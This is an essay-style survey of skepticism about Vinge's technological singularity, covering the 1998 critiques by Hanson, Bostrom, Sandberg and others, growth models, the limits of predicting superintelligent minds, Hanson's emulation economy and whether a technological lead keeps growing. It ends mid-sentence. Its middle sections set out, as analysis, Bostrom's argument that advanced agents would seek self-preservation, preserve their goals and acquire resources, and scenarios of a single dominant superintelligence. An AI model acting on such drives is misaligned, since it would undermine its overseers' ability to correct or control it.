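# Skepticism about the singularity: predictability, the growth of differences, and economic limits to accelerating change

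## The singularity claim and the objections of 1998

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which greater-than-human intelligence makes what comes next hard or impossible for people to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, began speaking about it in the 1980s and set out the case in a 1993 essay. Other writers have used the word for related ideas, such as steadily accelerating technology or machines that redesign themselves ever faster. Some skeptics doubt that machines will ever think. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, who all responded to Vinge in 1998, took powerful machine minds seriously but doubted some of the consequences he expected.

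### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

In the short piece *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) sketched the core of the singularity argument before it had that name. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to become "explosive" at that stage, advancing far faster than ever before in any field. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

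Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the sketch into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

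Those premises imply a series of machines, each better than the last. They don't specify the size of the steps or the time between them, so nobody can tell from them whether the result would be an explosion or a long, slow climb. Good also made a passing remark that matters just as much. Since machines would design all the later machines, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

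*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He saw four ways it might happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He suspected that amplifying people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing.

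Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that this could mislead. At a 1992 workshop, most participants estimated that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could have as little as one ten-billionth of the power needed. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the singularity might never arrive.

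Vinge's case for accelerating progress was an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can simulate trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and they would also invent still smarter machines. Vinge thought the change might take a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first such mind appeared. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress but no estimate of how much faster.

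The comparison with a wall came from Vinge's own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology will allow, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon, and even stories about an interplanetary civilisation seemed to lie beyond it. Vinge's explanation was that speed would be the least important difference between superhuman minds and ours. He gave the name "weak superhumanity" to a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" to one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. People trying to picture a strongly superhuman world would be as limited as the dog.

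The term predates Vinge. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge did not mean that anything becomes infinite, though readers often thought he did. In conference slides, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property is lost, and in physics a place where the rules profoundly change.

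### Thirteen comments and a reply

Hanson thought that by 1998 thousands of conversations about the singularity had produced very little close criticism. As he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he drew up a list of 34 people, including himself, and asked them for written comments. Thirteen commented, among them the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Hanson, Bostrom, More and Sandberg. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were on the list but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of technology that would extend human life and ability.

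The commentators in 1998 were mostly sympathetic to Vinge, which shaped their objections. Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly objected that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind, while this group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore a poor guide to whether machine intelligence is possible, since hardly anyone argued that it was not, but it shows how people who shared Vinge's starting point disagreed about the consequences.

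Bostrom did the most to clarify what they disagreed about. He separated three claims that the word "singularity" had combined. The first is that people will create superintelligence, which Bostrom (1997) defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The second, which he named verticality, is that change will become so fast that its curve looks vertical. The third is unpredictability, meaning that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. If the first two came true and the third failed, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that superintelligence was central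 and verticality "just a plausible side effect" of it.

Sandberg had meanwhile sorted the uses of the word differently, into three meanings that Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, passed on in his own comment. In the *transcension*, people change themselves into something more than human, by augmenting their bodies and brains or by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. The *inflexion point* is the middle of an S-shaped curve, where growth is fastest and starts to slow. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which things become too strange to predict or understand. This last meaning is the same as Bostrom's unpredictability claim and Vinge's wall. The inflexion point has no counterpart in Bostrom's list and does not fit the usual picture well, because change looks most dramatic there just as the slowdown begins. Sandberg thought the transcension the most dangerous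 of the three because it is so overwhelming that people stop asking questions. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings, including literally infinite progress, which he found few if any people willing to defend.

The critics granted a good deal. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already argued for superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, about when Vinge expected it. In his comment he doubted only that unpredictability would follow, even if the other two claims were true. Hanson accepted that within a century there would probably be uploaded humans who ran faster than biological ones and had begun to modify themselves. He expected them to bring spurts of economic growth and a somewhat thicker fog over the future. He objected to the idea of a wall hiding the future,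 and to the idea that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones at an ever faster pace. More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", had "no doubt" that people would achieve human-level machine intelligence. He questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly, since the next great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. He also questioned whether it would remake the world overnight.

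Eliezer Yudkowsky was at the other end of the group. He was then a young advocate of the singularity and later became a leading voice on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He held that a program that could improve itself might complete the whole runaway in a fraction of a second. His T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them, though he called that a target, not a prediction.

### What kind of fast

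Much of the dispute depends on the difference between fast growth and growth that keeps getting faster.

A quantity that grows by 5% a year doubles about every 14 years, whatever its size. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage rate and the doubling time are both constant. After a century the quantity is about 130 times as large as at the start, but it does not become infinite at any date. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, described technical progress as exponential, with scientific knowledge doubling every 10 to 20 years, or growing by about 3.5% to 7% a year.

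Now suppose the growth rate itself rises with size. The textbook case is the equation dy/dt = y², where the speed of growth equals the square of the quantity. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), so y is 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75, and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit of time, and y becomes infinite at t = 1. This is runaway growth, also called hyperbolic growth.

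Both cases fit the equation dX/dt = gX^φ from Sandberg's 2009 review, where X is knowledge, g sets the overall pace of growth, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the creation of more. With g = 1 and X starting at 1, the doublings go as follows.

| Exponent φ | Time from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | Grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer |
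| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Doubles at a steady pace for ever |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Reaches infinity at t = 1 |

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is above 1. Even 1.1 is enough, though the date is later (t = 10 in that case). Vinge writes of "an exponential runaway", but in these terms a runaway is different from steady exponential growth, which rich economies are used to.

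Benford's whole objection was that nothing real becomes infinite. Every singularity, he wrote, "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He was right, and Vinge agreed that nothing need be infinite, but removing the infinity need not make growth much less abrupt. With a limiting term that keeps y from passing 100, the equation becomes dy/dt = y²(1 − y/100), and y no longer goes to infinity. Yet it still climbs from 1 to 50 by about t = 1.03 and to 99 by about t = 1.08. People living through such growth would hardly notice the difference. Sandberg makes a similar point about economists who reject any model that runs to infinity, since such a model can fit well for a time before it stops applying. The verticality claim depends on how far and how quickly growth goes before the limit slows it.

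The critics of 1998 most often had in mind the limit set by diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. An apple picker might gather 40 kilos from the low branches in the first hour, 20 in the next, and 10 in the one after that, from the top of a ladder. If the yield keeps halving, the total never passes 80 kilos, however many hours the picker works. Good's chain of machines could go the same way. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later improvement is half the one before, then every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Whether intelligence behaves like the apple tree or like y² is a question of fact, and neither Good nor Vinge had measurements to settle it.

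### Three questions and their evidence

Out of the 1998 exchange come three questions that can have different answers.

No experiment can directly test whether people can predict anything about a world with superintelligence until such a world exists. Until then, people can judge the question by arguments about how far one mind can understand a more capable one, and by the record of those who have tried to forecast machine intelligence, including Good and Vinge.

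Sandberg asked whether differences between groups grow as change speeds up. Technology might accumulate in the hands of its leaders faster than trade, publication and imitation spread it to everyone else, perhaps until one small group dominates. His comment, republished with others from the exchange in *Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin et al., 2013), concludes that it is not obvious which tendency will prevail in the long run. He called for more careful study, and some of what he wanted to know can be measured, including how long new technologies take to reach poorer countries, how far the best firms pull away from the rest, and how soon rivals match a leading AI system.

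The evidence is richest on whether an economy can enter runaway growth. Economists have built growth models along the lines of the table above and worked out what would raise the exponent above 1. Historians of growth use estimates of population and output going back thousands of years to try to determine whether the doubling time has really been shrinking. National accounts and studies of research productivity show whether any speed-up is visible now. Because AI systems have begun to do research on AI, researchers can now observe Good's loop in operation and measure what each cycle yields.

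## The argument over predicting minds smarter than ours

Vinge supported the unpredictability claim by comparing people with goldfish. If a time machine brought Mark Twain, who died in 1910, to 1997, Vinge thought Twain could learn how the world worked in a day or two and would love it. A goldfish given the same lessons would remain "permanently clueless". More quotes the story and its moral in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*: until now technical progress has been the kind Twain could catch up with, but after the singularity people would be in the position of the fish. Vinge called things beyond that point "completely unknowable" in an interview that critics were already quoting in 1998 and that now appears as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010).

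Vinge did suggest how such minds might differ from ours. They might exchange thoughts at enormous and varying bandwidths, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their own self-awareness. He suspected that human notions of good and evil make sense only for separate minds that communicate through a channel as limited as speech.

### General thought as the dividing line

In his 1998 comment, Hanson rejected the analogy's premise that no creature can understand another that is much more intelligent. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whatever the size of the gap. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Hanson argued that people became general when they acquired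 language, and that some very stupid computer programs were general too, since they could take in almost anything that a person explained in enough detail. On this view, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and on how much it knows about minds. Hanson added that groups of people already understand and run systems too complex for any single member.

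Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, made a similar argument about computers. Many people can act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A computer with 16 megabytes of memory can hold more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both can do the same kinds of things, whereas a wristwatch cannot. Sullivan saw no evidence that any possible mind could exceed a person's in the way a computer exceeds a wristwatch. Older researchers in the sciences of mind complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing-list post of July 1998, argues that anyone who believes in such a mind would have to accept that this happens because no human can grasp the concepts that matter.

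The weak point in both arguments is the condition "enough time and memory". A person who would need ten thousand years to follow one decision by a superintelligence can understand it only in principle. Hanson also gave no reason to expect that a superintelligence would be willing to explain its decisions. His argument does refute the goldfish analogy, since people, unlike goldfish, can at least ask what a superior mind is like, but it does not show that they would find the answer in time to use it.

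Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that rested partly on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. The dispute has continued. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the psychologist Steven Pinker about AI models such as GPT-3, Pinker denied that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept. Aaronson defended the concept with the qualification that he could not define it exactly, though he could think of things an AI might do that would make him say it had arrived.

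### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom argued that if, as claimed, nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, no one could tell how present choices would affect it, and trying to make the singularity turn out well would be pointless. This is a weak proof that the claim is false, because a discouraging claim can still be true. It has more force against Vinge, whose 1993 essay urged people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared them to people who can start an avalanche with a small nudge, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. Anyone who recommends looking for the right nudge must think people can learn something about where the avalanche will go.

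Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected that economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Vinge had explained the lack of visible alien civilisations by saying that those past their own singularity are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom's first prediction conflicted with this, because a civilisation that rebuilt everything in its path would be easy to notice. In a reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge granted that intelligent species destroying themselves would better explain why we see none.

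Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was what he called the track hypothesis. It goes as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. A superintelligence will have technology powerful enough to make the world fit its values.
3. Only a fairly small number of values are likely candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people will hold at the time.
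4. Each such value picks out an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Once events start towards one of these end states, they will carry on until they reach it.

On Bostrom's argument, predicting the far future would mainly require working out who will build the superintelligence and what they will care about. He admitted that people might still be unable to predict the details. Someone who knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible might be unable to calculate what physical structure that requires, or to imagine how it would feel.

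Nearly everything depends on the first step, specifically the assumption that the builders' values carry over to the machine. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would unless somebody made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because nobody would choose to build one. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) still had the designers specify the original motivations, but he now called it "crucial" to make them human-friendly, since the machine might be unstoppable. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. He also warned that knowing how to build the intelligence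 would not make it easy to install a chosen goal.

So the park benches could come from an ordinary builder who fails at a hard task, not just from a perverse one. The developers of today's AI systems shape behaviour by training rather than by writing in goals line by line, and they cannot simply read off what the resulting system values. If they miss their target, the possible end states extend far beyond a few human values, and knowing what the builders wanted no longer tells anyone which one will result.

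Bostrom's paper does support the other assumption in the hypothesis, that a superintelligence would keep the values it starts with. An agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. But Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others might change them to make its promises believable, or because the others demand it. An agent might also change a complicated goal if storing it takes more resources than it is worth. Most of these exceptions involve dealings with other agents, so the track hypothesis is strongest where one superintelligence has no rivals. Whether that would happen is a separate dispute.

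### What physics and insects can show

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to some degree whenever we have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, for example, but the information available beforehand made it very probable that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. If the world after superintelligence were completely unpredictable, we would have no reason to think any possibility more likely than another, which Nielsen found ridiculous.

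He suggested starting with what no mind can do. By special relativity, signals that traveled faster than light would let people send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to reject both. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, yet no one had noticed the limit for more than half a century. In computer science, mathematicians have shown that no efficient method exists, on an ordinary or a quantum computer, for a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A machine could solve it in principle, but even modest cases need more time and space than any machine could have.

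Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted that Nielsen's examples were clear goals that nobody could attain. Nielsen conceded that such limits are not the most interesting thing to know about a future society, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about its politics or economics. Succinct Circuit Value also counts against Sullivan's argument about universal machines. If a superintelligence can be unable in practice to solve a problem that is solvable in principle, people can likewise be unable in practice to understand a thought that they could understand in principle.

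AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has added a limit from chaos theory. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, as large as the disks. No measurement can locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence can predict the thirteenth bounce. A good player can still keep the ball in play by reacting as it moves. But a superintelligence would also face surprises, and being smarter doesn't guarantee success where results depend on long chains of such collisions.

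Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, raised a different sort of partial knowledge in the open discussion that followed the comments (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998, a selection of the posts). He considered the idea that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether the model of the world built into their behaviour works for predicting people. A butterfly flees from large animals, and a person is a large animal that may be trying to catch it, so the model works in that case. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches do well around people without any grasp of what we are thinking. Finney concluded that we might predict posthumans in the few respects that matter to us while missing almost everything else.

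Finney's examples all come from insects that survived. Over many generations, natural selection adapted roaches to human houses and eliminated insects whose built-in expectations failed. People meeting a superintelligence would have no such series of trials. Insects also have no defence against something new, such as a chemical designed to kill them. Finney shows that very limited minds can make useful predictions about far greater ones, but he gives little assurance that these would include the predictions on which survival depends.

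### The rules that might not survive

In 1998 Yudkowsky gave the most radical defence of unpredictability. He argued that when people imagine a changed world, they alter a few details and keep most of the present one as a background. The regularities in that background ultimately come from evolution, physics at the everyday scale, and game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different aims deal with each other. He thought none of these would still be a guide. A superintelligence could override what evolution had produced. It would find everyday physics wasteful, because a basketball in flight uses an astronomical number of particles to compute one simple curve, and the same matter could serve as a computer. Game theory needs at least two agents in conflict over limited resources, and Yudkowsky doubted that there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent.

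This is a serious objection to Bostrom's second prediction, because we can't predict anything from economic rationality among competitors if there are no competitors. It weakens Nielsen's argument less, because his limits come from fundamental physics and mathematics and hold for whatever someone builds out of the basketball. Yudkowsky's own argument also depends on a fairly confident prediction about motives. He expected a superintelligence to turn waste matter into computers because more computing power would be useful to it, whatever else it wanted.

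### Vinge's weaker claim

Vinge partly conceded to his critics by restating his position in what he called a mild form. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said his intuition still favoured the strong form, but he also described a superhuman that people could understand fairly well. Only a small part of human thought is conscious, and the same might be true of a greater mind. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while an immense society of unconscious processes sorted and combined information beneath it. From outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge had offered the same idea in a 1997 interview with Natasha Vita-More, so he did not first get it from Hanson's criticism.

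In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that it was hard to object much to the restatement. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that the change would take a few years, which made timing the central issue. Nine days later, when Vinge repeated his two points and left the nature of the posthuman world open, Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

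Vinge later made the claim in a stronger form. Soon after retiring from the university, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity would be "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In a 2008 conversation with David Orban, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the event horizon.

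The phrase "on this side" still leaves open that the transition could look different to someone going through it. In the 2008 interview, Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything he said in 1982 except the name. Moravec said that a participant whose own mind improved along the way would find the transition smooth, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge allowed that this might make the whole point moot. He had resisted the idea in the 1998 discussion, recorded by Finney and colleagues, by comparing the transition to a four-celled embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that it seems odd to speak of the same individual moving along to better things. Moravec's point also doesn't help an unimproved observer who has to decide now what to build.

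### Moves, aims and results

Such an observer is like a novice playing chess against a strong program, who can be almost certain of losing but cannot reliably predict the program's moves. If the program has 20 legal moves on each turn, a novice guessing at random has a 5% chance of naming its next move and about a one in 10⁵² chance of naming forty in a row.

Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, covers this point in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build something that played better than they did, but they still knew what it was trying to do. Vinge ran into the same problem as a young writer, when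 he tried to write a story about the first person with an amplified mind and the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that such a character outwits everyone, but cannot invent plans cleverer than the author's own.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imagined opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move by lottery, using the same probabilities that you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. You therefore have the same expectations of both opponents on any given turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should worry, because it has probably found something you missed. The same surprise from RandomBlue should please you, because the move is probably a blunder. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the likely result from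 the probabilities of the separate moves. People cannot, so their confidence about the result has to come from what they know about how the moves are chosen.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a car ride in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A passenger in a strange city cannot foresee the turns that the friend who is driving will take, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. To predict this, the passenger must know that the friend wants to go there and knows the city well enough.

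In a world with superintelligence, neither side's aim nor its relative strength can be taken for granted. The rules of chess define winning, but nothing comparable defines a superintelligence's goals. Relative strength can also be misjudged. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess, the master David Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5 in 1978, so anyone who reasoned then that the machine must win would have been wrong. Even Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5. The method gives confident predictions when one side is far stronger and its aim is known.

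| What one tries to predict | A novice against a strong chess program | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Hardly ever | Hardly ever, except in very simple situations |
| Aims | Yes, the rules and the programmers settle them | Only if the designers succeed, or where almost any goal calls for the same means |
| Results | Yes, in outline: the program wins | In outline, if the aims and the balance of strength are known |

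Vinge's phrase "completely unknowable" covers every row of the table, but the argument from chess supports it only for the first. Even there, the argument fails in simple closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. In 1998 Yudkowsky still listed unknowability as a feature of his singularity concept, so he moved towards the critics on this point.

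The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* extends the same reasoning to agents that build other agents or rewrite their own code. A superintelligence designing a better successor could not list the successor's future actions either. The designer would have to satisfy itself that whatever the successor did would be good by the designer's standards. Each designer in Good's series of machines would therefore have to trust a successor whose actions it could not foresee.

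### Means that suit almost any goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper argues that some of an agent's aims can be predicted even when nobody knows its final goal, because certain means are useful for almost any end and a wide range of agents will pursue them. An agent with plans for the future can usually do more for them if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. It also has reasons to keep its goals unchanged, think better, improve its technology and acquire resources. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources after the last one, to keep checking that there really are 32. The argument is stronger for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would serve their ends.

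This supplies the reasoning missing from Bostrom's 1998 prediction about space. Once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, one successful launch is enough to colonise much of the reachable universe, so even a slight use for the extra matter would justify sending a probe. The rate of growth can also be predicted. If the colonised region is a sphere whose edge moves outwards at constant speed, its volume is proportional to t³, where t is the time since launch. The volume doubles when t grows by about 26%, which takes 26 years if the expansion is a century old and 260 years if it is a thousand years old. Matter is spread unevenly, so the actual growth would be less smooth, but growth that depends on new territory has to slow down in percentage terms, however intelligent the coloniser.

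Predictable aims are only a limited guide to what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom himself notes that it may pursue them by routes that have never occurred to anyone, and may even exploit unknown physics. Competition also matters, because an agent that arrives late may find that others have taken everything within reach. The means to an agent's aims also use up resources, so they are not always worth having. Better thinking is useful to most agents, but the sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock.

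An older objection also applies. On the mailing list, Dan Clemmensen (1998) praised the reasoning in a paper by Hanson that derived mathematical predictions about the world after the singularity, but complained that its assumptions about the superintelligence's structure and motives, though reasonable, were unsupported. Bostrom's argument removes much of the need for assumptions about motives, but it still assumes a structure: an agent that holds lasting goals and chooses its actions to serve them. The argument would not apply to a system that did neither, and such a system might be just as capable.

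### An economy of copied minds

If a superintelligence began as a copy of a human being, people might know its motives because they know their own. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance, and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is a detailed attempt to use it. An "em", short for emulation, is an uploaded person. Hanson supposes that engineers learn to make ems before anyone builds equally capable machines another way, and he uses ordinary economics and social science to predict what would follow.

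Hanson argues that because anyone with a computer can copy an em, the supply of labour can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Competition then pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Employers keep copying the most productive people, until most ems are copies of a few hundred originals. Because new workers don't need years to grow up and learn a trade, the economy might double every month or so. From there, Hanson goes on to describe em cities, careers and friendships. He thinks the era might last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, and he does not claim to see far beyond it.

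Vinge (1998) answered this kind of prediction eighteen years before the book appeared, in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list. He granted that uploading gets around most people's doubts about whether machine minds are possible, but he argued that a faster copy of a human mind is only weakly superhuman and that the person inside would not become much greater. Hanson's method works because ems remain human, so it doesn't cover the strongly superhuman minds that Vinge thought unknowable. It does show that we could still reason in detail about a world changed beyond recognition, with an economy doubling every month.

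Bostrom was also cautious about inheritance because copying a brain imperfectly, or improving it afterwards, could easily corrupt its motives. And the order of events that Hanson assumed now looks less likely, because the most capable AI systems so far have come from training neural networks on text and other data, without a scanned brain. The reasoning about wages in Hanson's book would also apply to trained software, since it assumes only workers that are cheap to copy and as good as people at most jobs. But the chapters on how ems would love, rest and make friends depend on the machines having human minds.

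## The argument over whether a small lead keeps growing

Bostrom's tracks assume a single superintelligence without rivals, while Hanson's economy of copied minds assumes a crowded market. Which picture is closer depends on what happens to a leader's advantage when everything speeds up, the subject of Sandberg's 1998 comment. Sandberg expected growth to continue and accelerate for at least a few decades, but he doubted that fast change would automatically put one small group in charge.

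### Building on technology and copying it

Sandberg argued that if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, differences between groups will grow. People who get a useful tool early are better placed to get the next one early, and rich countries can pay for the scientists and engineers who will make them even richer. He observed that many poor countries were doing reasonably well in 1998 but looked almost static beside the West.

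He was fairly sure that technology builds on itself. Some techniques, such as Roman concrete, disappeared with the civilisations that used them, but people generally pass on whatever stays useful. A Hellenistic Greek engineer could do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier and a bit more. New products also create new problems and wants, which whole industries exist to address.

He was much less sure that this process is faster than diffusion, the spread of technology and knowledge to those who lack them. Trade spreads both, and people who sell information still have it afterwards. The law of comparative advantage also gives an advanced group a reason to trade with a less advanced one. Suppose a worker in the advanced group can make 10 machines or 20 tonnes of grain in a year, and a worker in the other group can make 1 machine or 10 tonnes. To make one machine, the advanced group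 gives up 2 tonnes of grain and the other group gives up 10, so both gain if they trade at 5 tonnes a machine. But the weaker side doesn't necessarily gain more, so the gap can widen while they trade. Sandberg also suspected that people with advanced information mostly exchange it with one another.

Even people who have contributed nothing to science can read the latest results and build on them. Researchers in poor countries often could not afford the journals, though online archives were beginning to help. People were also adopting new technologies faster than before. Swedes in the 1980s nicknamed the mobile phone the yuppie's teddy bear because hardly anyone but the rich had one, but by 1998 owning one no longer indicated status. Sandberg cautioned that faster adoption narrows differences only if it keeps up with the arrival of new technologies.

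Sandberg's last argument was that a small group can't get far ahead in everything, because as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more fields. The group can hire the people it lacks, but then it is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely on its own would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. Software that could stand in for the missing specialists would make that group much smaller. Sandberg said he had assumed little about amplified intelligence, which he expected to speed up growth and perhaps diffusion as well.

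### Absolute and relative gaps

In a mailing-list post some months earlier, Sandberg had been gloomier, and had used equations to explain why. Each group has a level of technology Y, which changes at the rate

kY + l(S − NmY)

where k is the group's own growth rate, l is how strongly groups share, S is the sum of all the groups' levels, N is the number of groups, and m is what sharing costs the giver. The difference between any two groups then changes at the rate k − lmN. If sharing is free, as when someone puts a result on the internet, m is zero and the difference grows at the full rate k, however generous the leaders are. Sandberg concluded that help alone would never close the gap, and that the leaders would have to slow themselves down.

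That is correct for the absolute difference, but the same equations give the opposite result for the ratio. If two groups start at levels 100 and 10, with k = 5% a year, l = 2% and free sharing, they reach about 455 and 210 after 20 years. The difference has grown from 90 to 245, but the weaker group has risen from a tenth of the stronger one's level to almost half. The ratio is usually the better guide to whether one group could dominate another.

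A still simpler case, which is not Sandberg's, has one leader and one follower who copies. The leader grows at the rate g and the follower at a slower rate g′, but the follower also closes a fraction d of the gap each year. Copying pulls the follower up and slower growth pulls it back, and its level relative to the leader's settles at

d / (d + g − g′)

If the leader would otherwise grow 10 percentage points faster than the follower, a follower who closes 5% of the gap each year ends up at one third of the leader's level, and one who closes 20% ends up at two thirds. In both cases the lead is permanent, but it stops growing in relative terms.

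A six-month lead can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the economy grows and whether copying speeds up with it. For example, if the economy doubles every 15 years, as Hanson reckoned it did in the twentieth century, a group that is six months ahead is about 2% ahead in output. If the economy doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, a factor of 64. But if copying sped up as much as growth did, the follower's delay would shrink from six months to about a day, and the advantage would again be about 2%.

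### Dominant technologies

Some people in the singularity discussions expected a "dominant technology", one that would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. They proposed superintelligence, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Sandberg thought such a technology would have to meet four conditions:

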